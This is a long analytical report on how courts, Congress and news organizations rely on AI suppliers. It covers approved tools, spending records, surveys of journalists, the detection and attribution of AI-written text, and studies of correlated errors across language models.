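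The lawyers who appear before these judges may be using the same model and the same database. Reuters' *Anthropic expands Claude’s AI tools for law firms, lawyers* (2026) reported in May that Claude users can now connect to Westlaw and CoCounsel. Courts rely partly on losing parties to point out mistakes, as Shavell argued about appeals. If a lawyer searches Westlaw through Claude and the judge checks the result in CoCounsel, they could both miss the same precedent.

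### What each chamber of Congress allows

In June 2026, staff could use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in both chambers of Congress, but Claude only in the House. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, described these rules in an interview, *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026). The Washington Post reported the same rules in August, and NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reported no change by 23 September.

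Wilson told FedScoop that neither chamber of Congress publishes a list of approved tools or explains the requirements for approval (*ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*). Outsiders therefore have to piece the lists together from leaks and interviews.

The lists also don't show what staff may do with each tool. In 2023 the Senate first allowed ChatGPT and the forerunners of Gemini and Copilot, but only for evaluation or non-sensitive data. Since October 2025, it has had separate approvals for non-sensitive data and official Senate data. A list of product names would therefore look much the same in 2023 and 2026, although staff can now use the tools for far more important work. The House approves tools for defined uses. When it adopted this system in 2024, those uses included scheduling, translation and transcription, according to FedScoop's *House announces new AI policy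 establishing guardrails, approval process*.

The Senate's three products probably rest on models from only two companies, OpenAI and Google. Its Copilot runs in Microsoft's government cloud, where Microsoft did not offer Anthropic's models. The House has four approved products from four companies, but it would also lose more than one product if OpenAI's models failed.

The Senate also bars AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks by themselves. NPR quotes a rule that approved platforms can't independently access Senate drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats. Critics told NPR that this leaves senators writing rules for technology they have never used. But the ban also keeps the tools easier to replace. A staffer who pastes a document into ChatGPT can paste it into Gemini the next day, while an office with an agent connected to its email and files would have to rebuild those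 connections when switching suppliers.

Slow approvals can increase concentration, and may have done so among the federal statistical agencies. Wilson (2026) told House appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that reviews of more than a year are not uncommon and that some products never get a formal answer. She asked for $650,000 so that eight support agencies could each compare at least two platforms before committing to one.

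These agencies matter to any measure of overlap because some of them serve all of Congress. The acting Librarian of Congress requested $5.4 million for an AI platform at the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to both chambers. If the platform relied on a single model, that model's mistakes could reach House and Senate offices regardless of which chatbots those offices had chosen.

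### Approval, purchase and use in the House

Approval, purchase and use can differ widely. The House cleared Copilot for the whole chamber, but only about 3,000 of its 6,000 licences were in use by August 2026. That count may include staff who opened Copilot only once. Paperwork may partly explain the low uptake, because an office is supposed to have a written AI policy before it gets Copilot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

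Spending records differ sharply, and Copilot does not appear in them. POPVOX searched House accounts from January 2025 to March 2026 and found $156,693 of spending on identifiable AI products, 72% of which went to OpenAI. Most of the rest went to Otter.ai (speech transcription), Anthropic and Descript (media editing). Counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raises OpenAI's share to 89%, close to the 88% that Stan reported. The choice of category also greatly changes the HHI, which is about 0.54 for all the identified products and 0.81 for the three chatbot companies.

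The name Copilot doesn't appear in any of these payment records, but the $2.2 million that the House's administrative office paid Microsoft under labels such as "maintenance / repairs" may include spending on it. The only match for Gemini is a false one, a $63.75 food and drink purchase.

These gaps are large enough to change which company ranks first. If the House paid Microsoft $100 for each Copilot licence, the total would be $600,000, nearly four times all the AI spending that POPVOX identified. If it paid $1, the price some suppliers have offered federal agencies, the total would be $6,000.

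POPVOX found no AI suppliers in the Senate's accounts, but warns that this doesn't prove the Senate isn't using them. The Senate could produce a better figure by counting its free AI licences. According to the memo that 404 Media published, staff must choose either Gemini or ChatGPT for their free licence, so the two suppliers' shares would add up to 100%, unlike the judges' answers. The Senate would still need usage logs to show which staff depend on the tool they chose and how often they also use Copilot.

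### Personal accounts and unapproved tools

Some congressional staff use AI in ways that would not show up in official lists or licences. The aide who loaded years of messages into a personal Claude account told the Post that Claude updates his database of reporters with every new conversation. Claude also runs his office's budget for mail and advertisements to constituents. He would probably find it harder to work without AI than many of the 3,000 Copilot users would, yet he might not appear in any House record of AI use.

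A former senior House staffer described a "free-for-all" in which his office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude and staff used them however they liked. Representative Anna Paulina Luna told the Post she prefers Grok, which reporters don't list among the approved tools. Her office's use of Claude became public only because a staffer pasted part of its reply into an amendment summary.

Senator Bernie Moreno told an interviewer that his office has an AI "staffer" named Albert that does research. His office didn't answer when NPR asked what technology Albert runs on and whether it complies with Senate rules.

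These examples show that unofficial use exists, but not how common it is. One House aide told the Washington Examiner that about two thirds of the staffers he had worked with used a ChatGPT account daily. That is his impression of his own colleagues, who may not have been typical because he had worked as an AI specialist.

The House's rules make reliable survey answers harder to get, because penalties for misuse include suspension, dismissal, fines and imprisonment. Nobody the Post asked could name a staffer whom either chamber had formally disciplined, but a cautious aide could still leave out a personal account when answering a survey run by the House. An outside researcher who promised confidentiality would probably learn more.

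Unofficial use also changes the effect of losing a supplier. If the House withdrew its approval of Claude, staff with personal accounts could keep using it, so the disruption would be less than official records suggest. An outage at Anthropic would affect more staff than the records show, because it would cut off those personal accounts too.

State legislatures may depend on AI more heavily than Congress does. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including researching policy and writing legislation. South Dakota lawmakers have no full-time staff who could take over if the tools stopped working. Many state legislatures also have no AI rules, so they may have no list of approved tools to examine.

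### Courts and legislatures outside the United States

Research on judges elsewhere has focused on whether they accept AI. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites interviews in which German judges welcomed automating routine tasks such as issuing orders but were more critical of using AI to calculate risk scores. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) says a UK survey of judicial attitudes showed an open but cautious view of language models.

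Attitudes are a poor substitute for data on use. The same paper cites a survey of more than 440 lawyers in which 82% thought ChatGPT could be applied to legal work but only 3% were using it. Judges in two countries could also be equally enthusiastic about AI but rely on entirely different suppliers.

The UK survey is more useful as a model for getting judges to respond, because 94% of salaried judges took part. If 60% of respondents had reported using AI, the true share among all salaried judges would be between 56% and 62%, whether or not the missing judges used it. The equivalent range for the 502 judges in the US sample is 14% to 91%. Adding a question about AI products to a survey that judges already answer would probably produce better evidence than a new survey with a low response rate.

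International comparisons would need more than product names, because Copilot's default models differ by region.

### Questions for a common survey

Judges, clerks, legislators and their staff could all answer the same short form:

- Which of these products have you used for work in the past month, including AI features in research databases and search engines?
- How often did you use each one, and for which tasks?
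- Did you use an account from your institution, your office or yourself?
- If the product stopped working tomorrow, which tasks would stop or take longer, and what would you use instead?
- When you last relied on an AI summary or search, did you also read the original documents?

The form should name the products, because some people who use Westlaw's AI don't think of themselves as AI users. It should go directly to clerks and aides, since judges often don't know what happens in their chambers. To measure overlap, researchers would need to publish the number of people who use each combination of suppliers, at least for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

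Few users could name the base model behind a product, especially if the software chooses one automatically. Researchers should instead ask the institution's technology office to find out from the vendor which models and hosts handled last month's requests, in what proportions, and when they last changed.

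## What surveys, contracts and text analysis show about news organizations

Most news organizations don't publish AI inventories, as US agencies do, or payment records, as the House does. Outsiders learn about their AI use mainly from surveys of journalists, announcements of deals with AI companies, and software that looks for machine-written text in published articles. Surveys are the best source on which products journalists use. Text analysis detects undisclosed use, but it can't yet reliably identify which company's model wrote an article.

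### What UK journalists reported in 2024

The most careful baseline is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, based on a survey of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 27% used AI for some journalistic task every day, another 29% at least weekly, and 16% had never done so.

Those answers came from a question that listed 31 tasks. When the same survey asked journalists in general terms how often they worked with AI, only 34% reported weekly or daily use and 36% said never. The survey of federal judges had the same problem. The journalist survey also defined AI broadly enough to include simple rule-based automation, so its figures don't measure chatbot use alone.

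The most common uses were clerical. At least once a month, 49% of journalists used AI for transcription or captioning, 33% for translation and 30% for copy-editing or checking grammar. Smaller shares used it for story research (22%), checking facts or sources (12%) and first drafts (10%). Story research is closer to a newspaper's core duty than clerical work is, just as legal research is closer to a court's.

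Few newsrooms had built AI deeply into their work. A fifth of journalists didn't know how far their newsroom had integrated it. Of the rest, 40% reported no integration, about 45% called it limited, and only 4% called it extensive or full. An AI outage in late 2024 would probably have slowed many journalists down, but few newsrooms would have had to stop working.

Among journalists who could say where their main outlet's AI tools came from, 57% said it used only third-party tools, 34% said it combined them with in-house tools, and 9% said it used only its own. So at least 91% worked mainly for outlets with an outside supplier, and the share could be higher because an in-house tool can run on another company's model, as the FDA's Elsa does. The survey had no question about which companies supplied the tools, so it can't show whether two newspapers share a supplier.

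The response rate was also low. The researchers invited 18,263 journalists, and about 5.5% ended up in the final sample, compared with 22% in the survey of judges. Some invitations never arrived, so the response rate among journalists who received one was probably somewhat higher. The stated margin of error is 3 points for some questions and up to 6 for others, not counting non-response bias.

### Newer surveys and the suppliers they name

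Surveys from 2026 suggest that journalists' use of AI has grown. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that a fifth of the nearly 1,900 journalists surveyed by the media company Cision don't use AI, down from a third a year earlier. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) describes a survey of 448 people, mostly editors and executives, in 86 countries. Seventy-eight percent of their newsrooms used AI for transcription and translation, but only 10% gave this work to AI agents. The article doesn't name any suppliers.

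At least two of the new surveys report which AI products journalists use. One, by the Australian media company Medianet, found that 54% of journalists use generative AI, and gives figures of 66% for ChatGPT and 35% for Gemini. These must be percentages of AI users, since 66% is more than the share who use AI at all. Among all the journalists surveyed, the figures would be about 36% and 19%.

The other survey, by Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists, covered nearly 900 journalists, according to BriefGlance's *Journalism's New Paradox* (2026). Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade* reports that 18% use none of the listed tools, so the survey's percentages are based on all the journalists surveyed. ChatGPT was used by 47%, Gemini by 22% and Claude by 12%, according to Matter's *Examining Muck Rack's "State of Journalism in 2026" Report*, while 40% used transcription tools. In both surveys,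 ChatGPT has about twice as many users as Gemini. ChatGPT was also the most used general chatbot among federal judges.

Muck Rack's figures show that concentration can fall while exposure to one supplier rises. In a year, the share of journalists using ChatGPT rose from 42% to 47%, Gemini from 13% to 22% and Claude from 6% to 12%. ChatGPT's share of all mentions of these three products therefore fell from 69% to 58%, and an HHI calculated from those mentions would fall from 0.53 to 0.43. Yet an OpenAI outage would now affect more journalists than before. How badly it would affect them depends on how many also use Gemini or Claude, which these percentages don't show.

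### Income from AI companies

News organizations can also rely on AI companies for money. In a typical licensing deal, a company pays a publisher to let it train models on the publisher's articles or use the articles to answer questions. If the publisher lost that income, its reporters' software would still work, but some reporters could lose their jobs. An editor may also hesitate to investigate a company that helps fund the newsroom.

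Press Gazette, a UK trade publication, keeps a running list of these deals. These are the numbers of news groups it named under each of the main AI companies as of 31 May 2026, without image libraries and trade associations:

| AI company | News groups named |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 |
| Perplexity | 9 |
| ProRata.ai | 8 |
| Microsoft | 7 |
| Meta | 5 |
| Amazon | 4 |
| Google | 4 |
| Mistral | 1 |

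Most of these counts are minimums, because several entries end with "and more" and another lists over 500 publications for ProRata.ai. The OpenAI count is probably about right, since CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) put it at nearly twenty media groups.

At least 12 of OpenAI's 17 partners also have a deal with another company on the list. The Financial Times, for example, appears under OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and ProRata.ai. If OpenAI stopped paying, these partners would still have some income from AI.

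The list mostly covers large publishers. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* said OpenAI appears to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. This pattern roughly fits Germany, France and Spain, but not the United States, where OpenAI has about ten partners. CJR notes that the vast majority of publishers can't afford a formal deal or a lawsuit, so a small newspaper could depend heavily on ChatGPT without appearing in any tracker.

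Counting deals also ignores their size. Press Gazette cites reports that OpenAI was offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024, while its deal with News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years. Meta's deal with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year. A better measure would be each AI company's payments as a share of the publisher's revenue. A $2 million fee is 0.2% of revenue for a publisher that earns $1 billion, but 10% for one that earns $20 million.

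Some deals make publishers rely on an AI company for both money and technology. Press Gazette says such deals commonly let publishers use the AI company's technology to build their own products. OpenAI paid for Axios to open four local newsrooms, and Axios builds AI products with OpenAI's technology, according to Briefly's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. If OpenAI withdrew, Axios could lose both the funding and the tools.

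Other deals reveal little about which AI tools a news organization uses. The New York Times, for example, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft and licenses its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to CJR, but neither fact shows what its reporters use. The Tow Center's *AI Deals and Disputes Tracker* (2025) lists lawsuits, deals and grants from public information. It would be more useful for measuring dependence if it also recorded whether each publisher uses the AI company's tools and for what.

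Researchers could also test whether the money affects coverage by comparing how often newspapers published critical stories about OpenAI before and after signing with it, using newspapers without a deal as a control.

### How software estimates the share of AI text

One of the two main ways to estimate how much of a collection of text AI wrote is to train a model on examples of human and AI writing. The model classifies each article separately, and researchers count the articles it flags and adjust the count for its error rate.

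The alternative is to estimate how much of a whole collection a model wrote, without judging any single document. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 5% of model-written ones. If it appears in 1.6% of the sentences in a set of press releases, the model probably wrote about (1.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 15% of those sentences. In practice, the method combines evidence from many words. It can't identify individual authors, which makes it safer to use on newspapers, but it needs a large amount of text.

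### AI text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI-text classifier, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, labelling 5.2% AI-generated and the rest a mixture of human and AI writing.

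Few of these flags are likely to be false alarms. Pangram's developer reports that the detector wrongly flags about 0.001% of news articles, and an independent test found a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five (0.10%). At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be mistakes. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, so a check with a different detector would be useful.

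GPTZero, a rival product, agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of 500 articles that Pangram labeled human and on 78.4% of 500 that Pangram labeled AI-generated. If these rates held for the whole dataset, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of articles as AI-generated, close to Pangram's 9.1%. But about one in six of those would be articles that Pangram labeled human. The overall share is therefore more trustworthy than the label on any one article.

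Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at smaller newspapers, which may be a town's only watchdog, compared with 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000. The rate was over 15% at newspapers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at those owned by Hearst. If owners choose tools for all their newspapers, one supplier's failure could affect a whole chain, so an index should count the chain as well as its individual newspapers.

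Some AI text in newspapers comes from outside the newsroom. At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in summer 2025 but only 0.7% of other articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by guests, including US senators and governors, so a legislator's office that drafts with a chatbot could raise a newspaper's measured AI use. Pangram also found an AI-generated quotation, probably supplied to the reporter, in an article it otherwise classified as human-written.

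Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. They also checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written for invented or incorrect claims. They found at least one such claim in 41% of the AI group and 5% of the human group. This difference is a reason to worry about accuracy, but it doesn't show that different newspapers made the same mistakes.

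### Press releases and United Nations text

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated the share of text that AI had written or substantially modified in whole collections of documents, including 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from the United Nations. By September 2024, the share was about 24% for corporate releases on the Newswire service and 16.5% for those on PRNewswire. For UN releases, it rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

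These percentages are shares of sentences, so they can't be compared directly with the 9.1% for newspaper articles. If AI wrote a tenth of the sentences in every newspaper article, the share would be 10% by sentence but could be 100% by article.

Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions, and it overestimated the AI share by up to 3.3 percentage points. When the true share in UN releases was 10%, for example, the estimate was 13.1%. If the same error affects the main result, the UN figure should be about 10.6% rather than 13.7%, and the Newswire figure about 21%.

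The method also misses AI-generated text that people edited heavily or that closely imitates human writing. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest reading their results as a lower bound. However, the method has one error that raises its estimates and one that lowers them, and only the size of the first has been measured. The estimates also no longer rose quickly after late 2023, which could mean that adoption had levelled off or that newer models were harder to detect, so a flat line on such an index would not show that AI use had stopped growing.

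Reporters often work from press releases, and watchdogs from complaints. Liang and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or modified 17.7% of the text of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by August 2024. If an agency or newspaper summarized these documents with the same model, the model would be processing text it had helped write.

### Naming the model behind a text

Software that could identify the model behind an article would let researchers measure how much newspapers overlap in the models they use, without anyone's cooperation. It would also show the base model directly, which product lists seldom do.

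Under ideal conditions, text analysis can identify which AI model wrote a text with high accuracy. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on answers with their words shuffled still got 88.9% right, so much of the signal was in word choice.

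Editing makes it harder to identify which model wrote a text. When another model summarized the answers first, accuracy fell to 58.1%. Paraphrasing reduced it only to 91.4%, but that classifier had trained on paraphrased text, an advantage that someone studying newspapers wouldn't have. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) found that identifying the exact model became much harder after paraphrasing or a change of style. Distinguishing AI text from the human text in its test remained easy, so a detector could correctly flag an article as AI-written while an attribution tool named the wrong company.

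New releases cause more trouble than new subjects. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained attribution tools on the oldest of four versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and tested them on the three later ones. These are the results for the method from Sun and colleagues and for a new one, ATLAS, which learns how each family writes and picks the one most likely to have produced the text:

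| Test text | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, same kinds of text | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Same versions, new kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions, same kinds of text | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New versions, new kinds of text | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Even these tests are easier than the real task, because a single model wrote each text and nobody edited it. Of the newspaper articles that Pangram flagged, 43% mixed human and AI writing. A reporter might also draft with one company's model and polish with another's, in which case no single company's name would be correct.

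Attribution errors would distort a concentration index such as the HHI. Suppose every newspaper in a country used the same model, so the true HHI was 1. If an attribution tool with five possible answers was right 65% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over the other four, the measured HHI would be 0.45. Researchers who knew the tool's error rates could correct for this, but the rates change whenever a company releases a new version of its model.

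Errors can also make one company's share look larger than it is. Most classifiers can attribute text only to models in their training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A study of newspapers could exaggerate OpenAI's share in the same way if some reporters used a model that was missing from the classifier's training data.

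Attributing text to a particular AI model is currently too unreliable to support an index of which newspapers share a supplier. It could still help researchers decide where to ask questions, for instance if a newspaper chain's AI-generated text suddenly began to resemble a different model's output.

### Combining text analysis with surveys

Text analysis covers people who don't answer surveys or don't want to admit using AI. It can compare thousands of newspapers, including small ones that no survey samples well, and it can use archives to study AI use from before surveys asked about it. Once the articles are in a database, repeating the analysis every month is fairly cheap.

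Text analysis misses AI that doesn't write the published words. A newspaper could use AI to transcribe every interview, search leaked files and decide which tips to pursue, and still score 0% because people wrote all its articles. Some of these uses are more critical than drafting a weather report, a use that text analysis would detect. Only the journalists or their employer can say what work would stop without the tools.

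Researchers could use an outage to combine the two methods without attributing any article to a particular model. If ChatGPT failed for a day, the share of AI text should fall at newspapers whose staff write with it and can't easily switch. A chain that publishes 200 articles a day, with 15% normally flagged as AI text, would have about 30 flagged articles on a typical day, give or take five by chance, so a fall to 15 would stand out. A newspaper that publishes 50 articles a day, with 1.7% flagged, would average fewer than one, so a one-day drop would be undetectable.

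Researchers could then ask both newsrooms what else had stopped working that day, what they used instead and which stories they had to delay.

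## Whether shared models lead to shared mistakes

AI errors cause institutions to fail together only if their models make the same errors and the people using the models repeat them. Researchers have tested hundreds of models for the first condition, mostly on exam questions. Evidence on the second comes from smaller studies of forecasters, judges and law students.

### How often models pick the same wrong answer

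*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards on which many models answer the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The other, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer. They compared this rate with the rate expected if each model had chosen independently and at random among the wrong options.

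| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average error agreement | 60% | 42.3% |
| Independence baseline | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs of models above the baseline | 97.5% | 100% |
| Extra agreement if the developer is the same | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |

The last row suggests that counting suppliers is a poor way to measure shared error. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

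Some pairs of models make the same mistakes far more often than the average suggests. Two versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. For one model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A register of suppliers would list these two as unrelated, so researchers could also use an error test to decide when to ask a vendor which base model it uses.

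The same team had 20 models score 1,800 pairings of résumés and jobs, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor fits for the job. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would pick the same quarter. When the firms used different models from one company, only slightly more applicants got no interviews than with a random mix.

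Sharing the exact same model therefore seems to matter far more than sharing a developer. In a related simulation, firms hired best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Among the arrangements that used AI, they hired worst when they all used the same model.

### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

Two good models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract that agreement:

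similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement takes account of how confident each model is. If one model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. For questions with m options, expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

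A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 80% on four-option questions. If they were independent, they would be expected to agree about 65% of the time (0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3). If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were, as in the Kim study. If that pattern continued, upgrading every institution's tools would reduce total errors, but institutions would have a larger share of the remaining errors in common. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so someone would have to repeat the tests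 on newer models to see whether the pattern has continued.

Similarity between models also distorts how they grade each other. When nine models marked the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Audits of the AI tools that courts and watchdogs use should therefore grade them against answers that people have fixed in advance.

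### How the baseline can create agreement or hide it

Jo and colleagues dispute how much of this agreement needs a special explanation, because neither of the earlier baselines allows for some questions being harder than others. Nikhil Garg worked on both their paper and the Kim study, so the objection is partly a self-correction.

Suppose two models answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each gets 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 70%, and within each type their errors are independent. A baseline that uses only overall accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. But they should both be wrong on about 13 of the 100, because most of their errors are on the hard questions. Difficulty alone explains the four joint errors above the baseline.

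To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrow a method from educational testing called item response theory:

probability that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers subtract this predicted probability from each model's actual result and check whether the differences for two models are correlated. They treat each answer option as a separate item, so the method still captures which wrong answer a model chose.

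They applied it to 72 models on 14,042 questions from HELM and to 451 models on 11,994 questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard. The models looked at least as alike as in the earlier studies when the analysis had no term for difficulty. Adding that term sharply reduced the excess agreement, which became slightly negative for some pairs.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy. This conflicts less with Jo and colleagues' finding than it first seems to, because Jo and colleagues studied how much models agree, not how agreement changes with accuracy.

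The correction for difficulty can also go wrong in the opposite direction, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. Suppose three models from one developer all miss the same 20 questions out of 100. An analyst who sees only these three will conclude that those 20 questions are very hard and the other 80 very easy, so difficulty will seem to explain all of the models' agreement. Now suppose the analyst adds ten models from other companies, each of which misses about 30% of those 20 questions. Three independent models with that error rate would all miss a given question 2.7% of the time, so on average they would share less than one such error, compared with the 20 shared by the original three.

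Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. OpenAI's models showed almost no excess agreement when the researchers analysed them alone, but much more when they added other companies' models. They found the same pattern in simple models that predict people's incomes.

They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent, so a better statistical fit doesn't show which baseline is right. Someone has to decide which kinds of agreement not to count as evidence of dependence, and defend that choice. They recommend choosing a varied set of models, trying several reasonable baselines, and investigating if the baselines give different results.

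Their own investigation was inconclusive on HELM. Its models may be nearly independent once you account for question difficulty, or so alike that the data can't reveal their similarity. They did find some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models fell into two clusters that matched developer and model family more closely than strength in particular subjects.

For accountability institutions, the baseline matters more for choosing a remedy than for measuring harm. If four tools miss the exception in the annex because it is hard to spot, the 9,000 people in the benefits case still lose their payments, so the plain rate of joint failure is the right measure of harm. But changing suppliers would help only if the new model were better at spotting the exception.

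Researchers studying courts should estimate the difficulty of a passage from the performance of trained staff working without AI. If they used only models, a passage that every model misses but most clerks notice would count as difficult, and correcting for difficulty would hide a shared blind spot that an oversight body needs to know about.

### Limits on reducing joint error

If models do share errors, their developers might be able to train them to fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies this possibility in a simple setting where every case has a correct yes-or-no label. It defines the joint error on a case as the probability that all k models get it wrong.

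Separate data works best, because models trained on independent datasets make independent errors. The paper proves that when models share one dataset, the amount of data must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the joint error down to γ. Repeatedly halving the joint error therefore takes a steady supply of new cases, whichever algorithm is used.

Retraining on the same data can still help if the training method has a property called replicability. A replicable method gives the same answer from different datasets, with probability at least 1 − ρ, as long as its internal random choices stay fixed. If one run errs on a case with probability q, then k runs with fresh random choices all err with probability at most

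(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the possible datasets. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, three runs would all err at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. Three independent models would all err only 0.0125% of the time, so the guarantee is much weaker than real independence. Replicable methods also need a lot of data, and the paper concludes that splitting the data between models is usually more practical.

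Training on separate data is more useful for small in-house tools than for language models, which few courts or newsrooms train themselves. An agency and its watchdog that both want to sort complaints automatically could each train a classifier on a different half of the archive. Each classifier might be slightly less accurate than one trained on the whole archive, but the watchdog's would have a better chance of correctly filing a complaint that the agency's had misfiled.

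### When people pass a model's errors on

Suppose two institutions use the same model, which is wrong about 10% of files, and staff at each accept half of its errors. If each staff accepts errors independently of the other, both institutions repeat the model's mistake on 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% of files. If both staffs accept the same plausible errors, they repeat it on 5%. If each staff accepts only one error in ten, the shared mistakes fall to between 0.1% and 1% of files, depending on the same overlap. Supplier lists and tests of models don't measure these acceptance rates.

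In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for AI models' errors in the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that consulting all three is barely better than consulting one.

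The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half of the questions resolve "yes" and two people each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, even though they know nothing about the questions and guess independently. The comparison isn't exact, because the models did know something. A fairer test would compare their forecasts separately for the questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no".

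To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move towards those of the models, but both might simply have been closer to the truth. Spiro separated the two explanations with a regression:

change in crowd forecast = constant + b₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + b₂ × (model forecast − old forecast)

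The estimate for b₂, which measures how far the crowd moved towards the models' forecast, was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. This implies that if the models' forecast was 20 points above the crowd's, the crowd moved about half a point towards it. The interval runs from about half a point away from the models' forecast to about a point and a half towards it, so Spiro found no clear evidence of influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect the size of the estimate.

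Even a much larger study of this kind would be weak evidence about courts or newsrooms. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than any of the models, and the site reports a weighted median, which hardly moves if a few people copy a chatbot. A bigger problem is that the "after" forecast is the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and none of the three models existed. Spiro therefore tested whether very early chatbot use had pushed expert forecasters towards the forecasts of later models.

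Before ChatGPT was released, the crowd's errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Five data points are too few to prove much, but the result deserves a proper test. If models learned their mistakes from people, even a judge who doesn't use AI is not a fully independent check on it.

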